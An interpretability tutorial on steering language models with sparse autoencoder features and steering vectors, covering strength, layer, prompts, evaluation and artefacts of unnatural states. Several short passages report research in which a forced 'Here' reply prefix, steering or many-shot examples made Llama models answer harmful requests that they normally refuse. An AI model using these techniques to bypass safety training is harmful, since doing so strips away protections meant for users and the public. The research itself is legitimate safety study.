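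Researchers can also build a steering vector without an SAE, by averaging the model's states over texts that contain a concept and subtracting the average over texts that don't. This difference-of-means vector starts from a chosen concept, so it can't reveal what an unknown feature does, but it is useful for comparison. Templeton and colleagues built one for each of seven concepts, using a few examples per concept. Two of the vectors steered Claude 3 Sonnet about as well as the matching SAE feature, and the other five didn't steer it usefully. The comparison is biased towards the features, because the researchers only picked cases where steering with the feature had already worked.

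Adding and clamping can both introduce a feature where the model would not have used it. Multiplying can't. If the interpreter multiplies the feature's activation by $m$, the state becomes

$$x' = x + (m-1)\,f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Multiplying a feature's activation by $m = 2$ doubles its contribution, and $m = 0$ ablates it. Multiplication has no effect on tokens where the feature is inactive, so it is useful for studying what a feature does where it already occurs. Stoehr, Du and colleagues, in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, apply the same idea to whole activation vectors. Given the prompt "Rome is in", they look for a few vectors that they need only rescale to make the model switch from "France" to "Italy".

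Clamping a feature to a negative value is different from ablating it, because an SAE's encoder never produces a negative activation. The clamp therefore pushes the state in a direction that the feature itself never does. The results can still be informative. When Templeton and colleagues gave the model code with a bug and clamped the code error feature to a large negative value, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. When they also added an extra prompt symbol at the end of the text, the model rewrote the code correctly, though this depended on the details of the prompt.

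### Which layer and which tokens

An SAE feature belongs to the layer its SAE was trained on, so researchers can choose a layer only if SAEs exist for several. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured how much steering it took to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, 12 of 100 features never reached this threshold at layer 20, and 27 never did at layer 22. At layer 24, close to the output, so much of the text became incoherent that they left the layer out of their main analysis.

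Paulo and colleagues, however, found that effects on the output were easier to explain in later layers. The two results are compatible, because they adjusted the steering strength until every feature changed the output by the same amount, so features that needed stronger steering weren't at a disadvantage. Late layers may need stronger steering simply because every layer adds to the model's state, and the same coefficient is then a smaller share of the total.

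Templeton and colleagues steer at every token, in both the prompt and the reply. This makes the effect large, but it also changes how the model processes the question, which may itself cause an odd answer. Paulo and colleagues steer from the last token of the prompt through the generated text, which leaves the rest of the prompt intact. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) steers only at the last prompt token. That seems reasonable for short factual answers, but a single change may have little influence on the end of a long text. For interpretation, steering from the last prompt token through the generated text is probably the best default.

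### Which prompts and how many samples

A neutral prompt leaves the model free to write about almost anything. If the prompt is too restrictive, a feature can seem to have no effect. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, had Gemma 2 2B continue from "I think". Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, wrote 210 open-ended prompts, such as the opening of a haiku or a question about a favourite joke. They avoided questions with one right answer because a concept such as unicorns has no natural place in, for example, the solution of an integral.

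The alternative is to use prompts on which the feature is already active. These show what strengthening the feature does in its usual context, and would probably reveal that the "war" feature from business text makes the model write about trade wars and bidding wars. The disadvantage is that the unsteered model may already be writing what the feature promotes. Chalnev and colleagues found a feature that is active on the name of a month only when it follows a day, as in "1st of January". When they steered with it, the model wrote the digits of years. After a prompt ending in "1st of January", the model would often have written a year anyway, so the effect would have been easy to miss. Both kinds of prompt are worth trying, particularly because an effect can vary between prompts.

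The number of samples limits how small an effect one can detect. If half of a model's outputs mention a topic, the standard error of that share is about 16 percentage points with 10 samples and 3 points with 256, the number that Chalnev and colleagues drew at each steering strength. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses between two and seven random seeds per test, which is enough to notice that a model now mentions bridges in every reply, but not enough to establish a modest change in tone. The interpreter also needs unsteered samples from the same prompts to tell which themes the prompts themselves produce.

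### How to state the steering strength

The simplest way to report strength is to give the coefficient $\alpha$, but it is hard to interpret on its own. Khan and colleagues used coefficients up to 20 on Gemma 2 models, while Jørgensen and Hansen tried values from 100 to 575 on a model of the same family. In *Compositional Literary Primitives*, the useful range was 8 to 14 for a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 for a Gemma model. This gap is more likely to come from a difference in the size of the two models' internal states than from different conventions for the length of decoder directions, to which the paper attributes most of it. The paper's formula divides each direction by its length before multiplying by $\alpha$, so the added vector has length $\alpha$ in both models.

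Many researchers therefore use multiples of the feature's largest observed activation. *Key Path Identification* takes these maxima from Neuronpedia, a public database of features, and searches over multiples of them. Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to go beyond the observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because they change one feature at a time, whereas related features tend to be active together in ordinary text. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

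A multiple of the maximum doesn't show how large the change is compared with everything else in the state. Suppose the state has norm (length) 100, the feature's direction has length 1, and its largest observed activation is 20. Suppose also that the feature is inactive on this token and its direction is perpendicular to the state. A factor of 1 then adds a vector of length 20, or 20% of the norm, while a factor of 10 adds a vector of length 200, twice the norm. Later layers rescale the state before they use it, so a large addition also shrinks everything that was there before:

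| Factor | Length added | Share of the original norm | Original state's length after rescaling the total to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20% | 98 |
| 5 | 100 | 100% | 71 |
| 10 | 200 | 200% | 45 |

Steering at a factor of 10 adds a vector with twice the norm of the state the model has computed from the prompt, and the result may be unlike any state that ordinary text produces. If another feature in the same model has a largest activation of 4, the same factor adds only 40% of the norm. "Steered at ten times the maximum" could describe either case. The maximum also depends on the corpus, since a larger corpus may contain a stronger example.

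The size of a steering change relative to the norm of the model's state is easy to compute and allows comparisons between features and between methods. Bhalla and colleagues report it for this purpose, after setting a feature to a multiple of the largest activation of any feature in the current state so that the push adapts to the context. But two changes of the same size can have very different effects on what the model writes, because the later layers respond more to some directions than to others.

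The remaining option is to measure strength at the output. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the unsteered model's next-token probabilities $p$ with the steered model's probabilities $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero if steering changes nothing. At 0.5, the steered model gives about 40% less probability, on a geometric average, to the tokens that the unsteered model would have written. Paulo and colleagues choose a target value and search for a coefficient that brings the divergence within 10% of it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use targets of 0.25 and 0.5, each with one positive and one negative clamp. When they tried 0.5 and 1 on 800 features, their evaluation results were similar but the text became more degenerate. In part of their work, Chalnev and colleagues instead raise the steering strength until the model's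 cross-entropy, its average error in predicting text, is 0.5 above its normal level. On text that the unsteered model wrote, this should give the same result as a KL target of 0.5.

Fixing the divergence makes comparisons between features fairer, but it can hide how weak a feature is. The search increases the push until the output has changed enough, even if the feature normally does almost nothing. An interpreter should therefore report the norm share alongside the divergence. If a feature needs a push of twice the state's norm to reach a divergence that other features reach with a tenth of the norm, the steered text is poor evidence about the feature's ordinary role.

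### What happens as the strength rises

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out mathematically how a simplified language model responds to steering and compared the results with eleven real models. As the steering strength $\alpha$ rises, the probability of the target concept as a whole changes little at first, then rises steeply, then levels off. Most individual words for the concept become more probable up to some strength and then less probable, as a handful of tokens come to dominate. The paper used difference-of-means vectors, so the curves might look different for SAE features.

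Near $\alpha = 0$, steering increases cross-entropy in proportion to $\alpha^2$, so a small push does little harm and doubling it does about four times as much. This suggests a usable range of $\alpha$ in which the concept already appears and the text is still varied. The range depends on the prompt because the peak for each word also depends on the prompt.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that steering a transformer at every position makes its logits approach the vocabulary projection of the steering vector as the steering strength $\alpha$ grows. At very high strength, the output therefore no longer depends on the prompt, and the interpreter could learn as much from a single matrix multiplication. In their experiments at $\alpha = 200$, the most probable tokens for joy included "happiness" and "laughter". For lying they included "thieves" and "absurd", but also "truth". Sometimes the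 most probable tokens were punctuation instead, and the measured presence of the concept fell even though the steering was stronger.

To choose a strength, Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the point where the output clearly degenerates, for example because a few tokens take nearly all the probability or the prompt stops affecting the output, and then searching below it for the strength at which the concept appears most often without too large a rise in cross-entropy. This search has to be done separately for each feature. Khan and colleagues found that 88 of 100 features at one layer reached their refusal threshold, but the coefficients required ranged from 2 to 10. Features with close neighbours among the decoder directions tended to need smaller coefficients. They suggest that pushing along one of these directions also activates the neighbouring features, in which case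 the result is not due to that feature alone.

Steering experiments also need a rule for discarding broken text. Khan and colleagues discarded an output if it had fewer than five tokens, repeated a token more than 15 times in a row, or was extremely improbable according to the unsteered model. At layer 20, this removed about 24% of the outputs. Such a filter keeps gibberish from counting as an effect, but researchers should report how much it removed. If it removed most of the text at some steering strength, the remaining text is an unrepresentative sample of what steering does at that strength.

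### Who reads the outputs

Reading a few dozen outputs is a good way to begin, because a person can notice effects that nobody thought to look for. But someone who has just seen a feature's activating examples is likely to find the same theme in the steered text. It is safer to mix steered and unsteered outputs, hide which is which, and write a description before looking at the activating examples. To test an existing explanation, one can give it to a judge who tries to tell the steered outputs from others. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' version, the judge is a language model that also sees outputs steered with different features.

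Judge models usually score the quality of the text as well as the presence of the concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, have a judge give 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($u$) and writing fluently ($v$), and take the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/u + 1/v}.$$

If any of the three scores is zero, the total is zero. This suits someone who wants a usable model, but it can mislead someone trying to interpret a feature. A feature that makes the model ignore every instruction and write about weddings scores zero even though its effect is very clear, so the separate scores are more informative than the total.

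Scoring unsteered text with the same judge also gives a useful baseline. Chalnev and colleagues' judge gave ordinary output from Gemma 2 2B only 0.64 out of 1 for coherence, so a steered text that scores 0.6 has lost little coherence. Khan and colleagues detected refusals by keyword and found that this caught only 57.5% of them. Because the method missed softer refusals, features probably looked harder to steer than they were.

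Chalnev and colleagues also used an SAE to analyze the outputs. They generated 896 short texts with and without steering, ran the texts back through the model, and measured the change in each SAE feature's average activation. The features that rose included those for the last digit of a year and the third digit of a year after 2000, which is how they found that the month feature produces years. The method needs no prior guess about the effect, but it can only detect effects for which the SAE has a feature. An interpreter also has to discount very common features, since the largest rise by far was in a feature that is active on 45% of tokens and has no clear meaning.

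The set-ups differ a lot, which makes it hard to compare results between them:

| Work | Prompts | Tokens steered | Strength | Outputs | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalnev and colleagues | "I think" | All | Range of coefficients | 256 per strength, 32 tokens each | Judge model scores topic and coherence |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | 3 open-ended | All | KL of 0.25 and 0.5, both signs | 12 per feature, up to 25 tokens | Judge model matches outputs to a description |
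| Paulo and colleagues | 30 that activate the feature | Last prompt token onwards | Fixed KL | 30 per feature, up to 8 tokens | Language model's probability for the explanation |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | 20 instructions | All | Best clamp for each feature | 20 per strength | Judge model gives the three AxBench scores |
| Taimeskhanov and colleagues | 12 | All prompt tokens | Range of coefficients | 384 per strength | Judge model says whether the concept is present |

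### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues also devised a score for explanations of what a feature does to the output. They give two reasons for wanting such explanations. First, a feature's effect can be much easier to describe than its inputs. To say exactly when a feature is active, an explainer has to approximate everything the model computed up to that point, which may be very hard when the model is capable and the task is difficult. The effect may still be a simple pattern of words. Their example is a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation. The only simple description of its inputs is that they are places where such words are likely to come next, and its explanation had a detection score of only 0.6. Second, anyone who wants to steer with a feature needs causal evidence.

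Paulo and colleagues start with 40 excerpts that activate the feature, drawn evenly from weak to strong activations. They cut each excerpt off at the first token where the feature is active, and use ten of the resulting prompts to write the explanation. They give a language model each prompt with a list of the next tokens whose probability rose most under steering, and the model then summarises what the feature promotes. Because the lists come from probabilities and not generated text, this step has no sampling noise.

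The other 30 prompts are for scoring. The model continues each prompt once normally and once with steering, for at most eight tokens. A second language model then reads the result, followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and the experimenter records how much probability it gives to the explanation as the next words. If $z$ is the explanation, $s$ a steered text and $g$ a normal one, the score is

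$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid s) - \log p(z \mid g)\big].$$

Suppose the second model gives "reputation" a probability of 0.02 after a steered text and 0.001 after the normal one. That pair contributes $\log 20$, or about 3, to the score. A score near zero means that the steered texts make the explanation no more probable than the normal ones do.

The score is only meaningful at a fixed steering strength, so Paulo and colleagues fix the KL divergence. A very strong push can make any feature look easy to explain, because the model writes the same few tokens whatever the prompt, and a description of those tokens will score well. They also ran two controls, one using an SAE made of random directions and the other using real features with shuffled explanations. Real features with their own explanations scored higher than both.

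Fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation. Some features with poor input explanations therefore have clear effects on the output, but the correlation is too weak to predict such effects from a low fuzzing score. Intervention scores were low for nearly all features in early layers, but these features may still affect the output in ways the test misses. Eight tokens are enough to show that a feature promotes certain words, but they would barely show a change in the structure of an argument or the accuracy of an answer.

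### An early trial on Claude 3 Sonnet

In October 2024, Anthropic published a quantitative trial of feature steering by Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues. Until then, the evidence about steering Claude 3 Sonnet had been mostly striking examples. The researchers picked 29 features related to social bias and political ideology and steered with each at factors from −20 to 20. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, and with a set of medical questions. For all 29 features, accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

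Within the range, many features had the effects their descriptions suggest. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and one for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47%. But a feature described as "gender bias awareness", which is active on discussions of gender bias, raised the model's gender bias score by 10% as the factor went from −5 to 5. It also raised the age bias score by 13%, although it isn't necessarily active on text about age bias. Similarly, the anti-abortion feature raised anti-immigration answers by about 22%, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs changed them by only 4%.

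*Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus et al., 2024) includes outputs that suggest why more "awareness" can mean a higher bias score. The prompt asked the model to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question. Without steering, the model offered several versions, using both "he" and "she". At a steering factor of 5, it wrote "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, it wrote about women in elementary teaching instead. A feature can make the model write about gender stereotypes without making it avoid them, and this feature's label named only the topic.

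The effects on other topics are harder to interpret, because ordinary prompts also produced them. The appendix reports that when the researchers instructed the model to hold various views on abortion, its share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16% to 51%. The spillover from abortion to immigration may therefore reflect how the model associates political opinions rather than a fault in the feature. This evidence is only suggestive, since there were five prompts per topic.

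The trial also had technical limits. The researchers estimated each answer's probability from only 10 samples per question. Averaging over many questions reduces the error, but the plots still fluctuated, especially around a steering factor of zero, and the researchers could have missed small effects. They steered the question as well as the answer, so some of the change may have come from how the model processed the question. All the tests were multiple-choice, and they covered only 29 of the SAE's 34 million features. The researchers chose these features for their topics, so the sample is not representative.

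### What later trials changed

Later researchers dealt with several of these limits. Paulo and colleagues left most of the prompt unsteered and took the explainer's evidence directly from the token probabilities. Wu and colleagues moved to open-ended writing, using hundreds of concepts and a judge model. They chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and measured the result on the other half, so that a lucky choice of strength couldn't inflate the score. They also compared steering with asking the model to include the concept, and asking worked better than every steering method they tried. SAE features did worse than difference-of-means vectors.

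Jørgensen and Hansen showed that part of this poor result came from how the features had been labelled and used. They used labelled posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, to match features to topics. They then kept the features that had a measurable effect on the output and chose a separate strength for each. Steering with these features did nearly as well as fine-tuning on the same benchmark, but still worse than prompting. Since they changed both the labels and the choice of strength, it isn't clear how much each contributed.

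Steering can also reduce a model's capability. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a commercial tool that takes a request such as "be funny" and adjusts several SAE features to meet it. On 171 MMLU questions, accuracy fell from 66% with prompting to 46% with Auto Steer for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 87% to 73% for a 70-billion-parameter one. Steering changed the model's style more than prompting did, but the smaller model's average coherence fell from 4.6 to 2.2 on a five-point scale.

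This is consistent with the range that Durmus and colleagues found, because Auto Steer changes several features at once and sets them to produce the requested behaviour, without keeping them within limits that preserve accuracy. It does show that a range that is safe for single features may not be safe for a combination. The loss of accuracy matters more to an interpreter than the finding that prompting controls a model better, since a prompt doesn't reveal what a given feature does. If a feature seems to make a model careless or confused, one should check whether other features do the same at an equal KL divergence before putting "confusion" in its explanation.

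## Telling a feature's effect from the effect of an unnatural state

Steering can put a model into an internal state that no text would produce. The output may then reflect how the later layers handle an unfamiliar state rather than what the feature does in ordinary use. If a model starts writing short, anxious sentences under steering, the feature may promote anxiety, or any push of that size may break the text into fragments that a reader takes for anxiety. Broken text and lost accuracy, such as Durmus and colleagues found at high steering factors, are warning signs. These signs are absent when an unnatural state produces fluent text that fits the expected explanation.

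### Steered states that no prompt can reach

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, there is zero probability that any prompt produces exactly the same internal state as steering. The proof uses a counting argument. A model has a finite vocabulary and context window, so there are finitely many prompts, and these can produce only finitely many states at a given layer. Those states are isolated points in a continuous space of possible vectors, so adding a steering vector to one of them will almost never produce another.

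The theorems cover random steering vectors, difference-of-means vectors, and vectors chosen to make the steered state match another prompt's state at one token. In the last case, the two states almost surely differ again at the next token. The proofs treat the distance between the steered and natural states as a real-analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero, so finding one setting of the weights for which the two states differ is enough to prove that they almost surely differ.

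This requires smooth activation functions, such as GELU or tanh, and weights that were randomly initialised and then trained for a finite number of steps. The theorems also treat states as exact real numbers, so they don't cover the rounding that computers do, although Mishra and colleagues got the same experimental results with a model stored at 4-bit precision.

The theorems aren't stated for SAE decoder directions, but the counting argument extends to them. For a given text and direction, every steering strength $\alpha$ gives a different state $x + \alpha d_i$, and all but finitely many of these states are unreachable, meaning that no prompt produces them. This applies equally to a push of one millionth of the state's norm and a push of ten times the norm, so it doesn't show how far a steered state is from natural ones. Unreachability alone is therefore no reason to distrust a steering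 experiment.

It also doesn't follow that no prompt produces the same behaviour, although Mishra and colleagues sometimes say so. In one of their tests, forcing replies to begin with "Here" raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B answered from 4% to 93%, compared with 99% under steering. A version of the model with extra safety training resisted "Here" completely but still answered 91% of the requests under steering.

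*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a steering vector that was an average of changes text had caused in the model's internal state. The experimenters started with text suffixes optimised to make Gemma 2 2B answer in German. They measured how each suffix changed the internal state, averaged the changes, and added the average to the state as a steering vector. At twice its original size, the vector produced German on 80% of 30 prompts.

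The same behaviour can come from quite different internal states. Mishra and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. With 32 or more, the model often complied with a new harmful request, as it did when steered. But the more examples it was given, the further its internal states moved from the steered ones.

### Hidden pathways

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, examined three common kinds of intervention, including difference-of-means vectors and SAE reconstructions, and found that all of them moved states away from the natural distribution. Whether this matters depends on what the later layers do with the change. If a layer multiplies the state by a matrix $W$, and the change $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then

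$$W(x+v) = Wx + Wv = Wx,$$

and the layer's result is exactly what it would have been. Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless. A change can also be harmless if the later layers depend only on the sign of some quantity and the sign stays the same.

A divergence can be harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit or direction that is inactive on all natural states in a given context but becomes active under the intervention and affects the output. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a very small network. Its state has four entries, $h_1$ to $h_4$, which feed three ReLU units. The network assigns an input to class A if the units' activations add up to more than zero, and otherwise to class B. The third unit computes

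$$\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

There are two natural states for each class. The difference between the class means is $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ -0.5)$, and adding this vector to either of the B states makes the network answer A:

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
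| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steered B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steered B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

An interpreter who looked only at the output would count both experiments as successes. When steering starts from (0, 0, 1, 1), the answer comes from unit 1, which also detects one of the natural A states. When it starts from (0, 0, 1, 0), the answer comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. Steering has pushed the last entry to −0.5, a value that never occurs naturally, and we learn nothing from the result about how the network recognises A.

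Grant and colleagues confirm this by moving the steered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, after which the network no longer answers A. This check is less convincing than it seems, because the nearest mixture is the midpoint of the two A states, which has a sum of zero. The average of two natural A states can therefore be a state that the network doesn't classify as A, and the same problem can arise when a steering vector comes from averages.

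An unnatural state can also have effects that an experiment does not trigger. Grant and colleagues add a layer to the network, with an extra input that represents the context. In most contexts the steered state still gives A, but in some it gives a third class that no natural state would give there. They call this a dormant behavioural change. Since nobody can test every context, they recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the state and trying it in varied contexts.

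How much a divergence matters depends on the claim. In both experiments, adding the vector makes the network answer A, but the experiment that used unit 3 does not support the stronger claim that the network represents A with that vector. The weaker claim is often enough for someone who only wants to control a model, but an explanation of a feature usually implies the stronger one.

### Steering vectors far larger than natural changes

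*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) describes an edit that the model does use in its normal computation. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to follow a sequence of moves and write down the position after each one. Part of the position is a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the internal state at one token and left the written text unchanged. The model applied the next move to the edited value on 80% of test items in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for control edits. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit hadn't just pushed the model towards one answer.

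They then tested function vectors, which researchers build by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. A Qwen model had to put verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model had to translate English into Spanish. Each test prompt contained demonstrations with scrambled answers, such as "dog → gato", and the aim was to restore the right answer by intervening at the last token. As a reference, Shih and colleagues replaced the state there with the one from the unscrambled prompt, at the chosen layer and every later layer. The table gives the effect of each intervention as a share of the gain from this reference:

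| Intervention at the last token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| State from the unscrambled prompt, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Three other structured directions, same size as the function vector | 0.612 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |
| Random direction, same size as the function vector | 0.175 | Within the same range |

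The natural change is the difference between the model's states on the scrambled and unscrambled prompts. At full size, the function vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At natural size, the vectors did almost nothing, and neither did the model's own state from the unscrambled prompt. The successful vectors therefore didn't work by recreating the state the model has at that layer when it does the task.

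The ratios of 77 and 26 may be partly due to the choice of layer. Shih and colleagues intervened at an early layer (block 7 in Qwen and 8 in Llama), where the last token's state may contain little information about the task. That would explain why the natural change is so small and why transplanting the state has so little effect, especially since the later layers still attend to the scrambled demonstrations. The study covers only one task and one layer per model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there.

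One of their follow-up tests would be useful for any feature that seems to represent a concept. They kept the task the same but changed which word stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new mapping, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old word. An interpreter could ask a model to use an invented word for "bridge" and see which word the feature promotes.

### Steering along natural states

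If steered states cause problems because they are unnatural, one remedy is to keep them close to natural ones. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the internal states for each correct answer. The seven averages lie in order around a loop. The researchers fitted a smooth curve, which they call the activation manifold, through these averages and then moved the state from one day to another in two ways.

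When they moved it in a straight line, the path cut through the inside of the loop. The model's answer jumped between days that aren't consecutive, and sometimes unrelated words became more probable than any one day. When they moved it along the curve, the probability passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday and so on. They got similar results for months, letters and ages. On average across the four tasks, moving along the curve gave outputs 2.8 times closer to the model's normal outputs than moving in a straight line did.

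Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in reverse, searching for internal states that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. For weekdays, the states they found followed the curve more closely than a straight line did ($R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42), though the $R^2$ for ages was only 0.47. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also found that steering along a straight line gave unnatural predictions and that following the curve of natural states reduced the problem.

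These results show that some odd outputs under steering come from the path rather than the concept. They also support the point that exact reachability isn't what matters, because the outputs along a fitted curve look natural even though no prompt produces most of its points either. The method is less useful for finding out what an unknown feature does, because it needs a concept with a known structure and many natural examples of each value, and a single SAE feature comes with neither.

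### An effect at close to natural scale

Steering doesn't always need a very large push. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how a model produces a phrase such as "highly likely" when asked how confident it is in its answer. In Gemma 3 27B, steering at the line break right after the answer changed the stated confidence, but steering one token later had no effect.

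To find out whether the disturbance itself could explain this, Kumaran and colleagues measured how much steering changed the state's direction and norm. They compared these changes with the differences between pairs of states from 3,000 trials without steering. At the line break, the middle 90% of these pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.998 to 1.000, where 1 means the same direction, and a norm ratio of 0.90 to 1.10. The lower steering strength, which added 6% of the state's norm, gave a cosine of 0.999 and a norm ratio of 0.96 to 1.04, both within the natural range. At the higher strength, 15% of the norm, the ratio was still in range but the cosine fell to between 0.992 and 0.994. Their figures therefore show that only the lower strength stayed within natural variation on both measures, although they describe all of these values as well within it.

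They also point out that steering moved the state about equally far at the control token, where it had no effect. In another test, they disrupted the answer and then restored the original state at one token. This recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence at the line break, compared with −1.4% at the control token. These results are good evidence that a general disturbance didn't cause the effect, but the later layers may make little use of the control token, in which case no disturbance there would show up.

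Their swap experiment avoids much of this problem. They replaced the state at the line break with the state from a different question. The model had produced every transplanted state from real text, although not in combination with the surrounding tokens. When the model was confident in its answer to the original question but not in its answer to the other, the swap lowered its stated confidence. The drop was larger than in swaps between two confident answers, which showed how much disruption any foreign state causes.

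### Checks on a steering result

An interpreter can run several checks on a steering result, most of which need little beyond the original set-up. The most important is to steer with random directions of the same norm, at the same layer and tokens and on the same prompts. If they produce the same theme, the theme isn't specific to the feature. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared difference-of-means vectors with three controls: random directions of equal norm, vectors from the same examples with shuffled labels, and directions that disturbed unrelated prompts as much as the real vectors did. The real vectors had an average gain of 0.124, while all three controls stayed near zero. The paper adds that such a result doesn't show that the direction is the model's only representation of the behaviour.

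Random directions alone are too weak a control. In Qwen, the function vector scored well above the random direction (0.544 to 0.175) but slightly below all three structured directions. Two of those came from the difference between unscrambled and scrambled prompts, so they would be expected to help, but the third was a function vector for another task. For an SAE feature, the corresponding control is to steer with the decoder directions of several unrelated features at the same norm.

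This is especially important for SAE features because they may need large pushes to have an effect. In a preliminary experiment on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B, researchers rotated the state at an early layer towards various directions, keeping its norm fixed, and measured how much the state near the output changed. Contrastive directions, such as the difference of means between English and Mandarin text, had a strong effect at small angles. The decoder directions of SAE features needed much larger angles and mostly behaved like random directions, even when the features were active on the prompt.

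The random directions in that experiment were differences between states on unrelated texts, which makes them a harder baseline than pure noise. The experiment measured only the size of the response, so SAE features could still differ from random directions in what they make the model write. But if an SAE feature has to move the state that far to affect the output, a random direction of the same size will probably affect it too. The interpreter should compare the content of the outputs, not just how much they change.

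A strong response to steering isn't evidence that the direction represents a concept either. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) looked for the directions that a model's behaviour is most sensitive to. Steering along them reversed the intended behaviour in every condition tested.

A dose-response curve shows whether the effect appears before the text starts to break down. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, take two answers to the same question, $A_p$ with the concept and $A_n$ with its opposite, and measure

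$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P(A_p)}{P(A_n)}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P(A_p)+P(A_n)}{1-P(A_p)-P(A_n)}.$$

Preference measures which answer the model is more likely to give, and utility measures whether it is still likely to give a sensible answer. In their experiments, preference rose roughly in a straight line at small strengths and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero and fell on both sides. If preference rises while utility is still near its peak, the direction probably causes the effect. If preference doesn't change until utility drops, the disturbance is a more likely cause. Log-odds are better than probabilities for this plot because, for a rare concept, a steady rise in log-odds can look like no effect followed by a sudden jump when plotted as a probability.

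Xu and colleagues explain the fall in utility by assuming that states become less "valid" as they leave the natural region. Their curves fit the data with $R^2$ above 0.95 in most cases, but the formula has several free parameters on each side of zero, so the good fit is weak evidence for that explanation.

The interpreter should also steer at natural scale, by clamping the feature to values it reaches on ordinary text. An effect at this strength is good evidence about the feature's normal role. If the effect appears only at greater strengths, the feature may still have a role in combination with others. In that case, the interpreter should report the strength at which the effect appeared and describe it only as something the direction can do.

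Ablation tests the opposite change, on inputs where the feature is already active. The change can't be larger than the feature's contribution, so an artefact is less likely, although the resulting state can still be unnatural. If amplifying a feature adds a theme and ablating it removes the theme, that is strong evidence that the feature normally contributes to the theme. If ablation changes nothing, the model may have the same information elsewhere. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons in text before it answers, Kumaran and colleagues found that restoring the state after the answer recovered some of the model's confidence, but replacing that state with an average had no effect. The reasoning text probably carried the same information.

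Finally, one should measure how far steering moves the state, compare this with natural variation at the same layer and kind of token, and preferably report changes in direction and norm separately. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that direction carried most of the information about the concepts it studied, while the norm affected how stable the text was.

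Neither the cosine with the original state nor the change in norm can rule out a hidden pathway. In Grant and colleagues' small network, the steered state that activated unit 3 through a hidden pathway looks ordinary by both measures. Its cosine with the original is 0.76, while no two natural states have a cosine above 0.71. Its norm is 1.32 times the original's, and the norms of natural states differ by a factor of up to 1.41. A better check is the dot product of the state with the steering vector, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 on natural states. It is 0.75 for this steered state, which is outside that range, and 0.25 for the one that used a natural pathway. For an SAE feature, the same check takes one dot product per token with the decoder direction, and it can detect a push that the cosine and the norm both miss.

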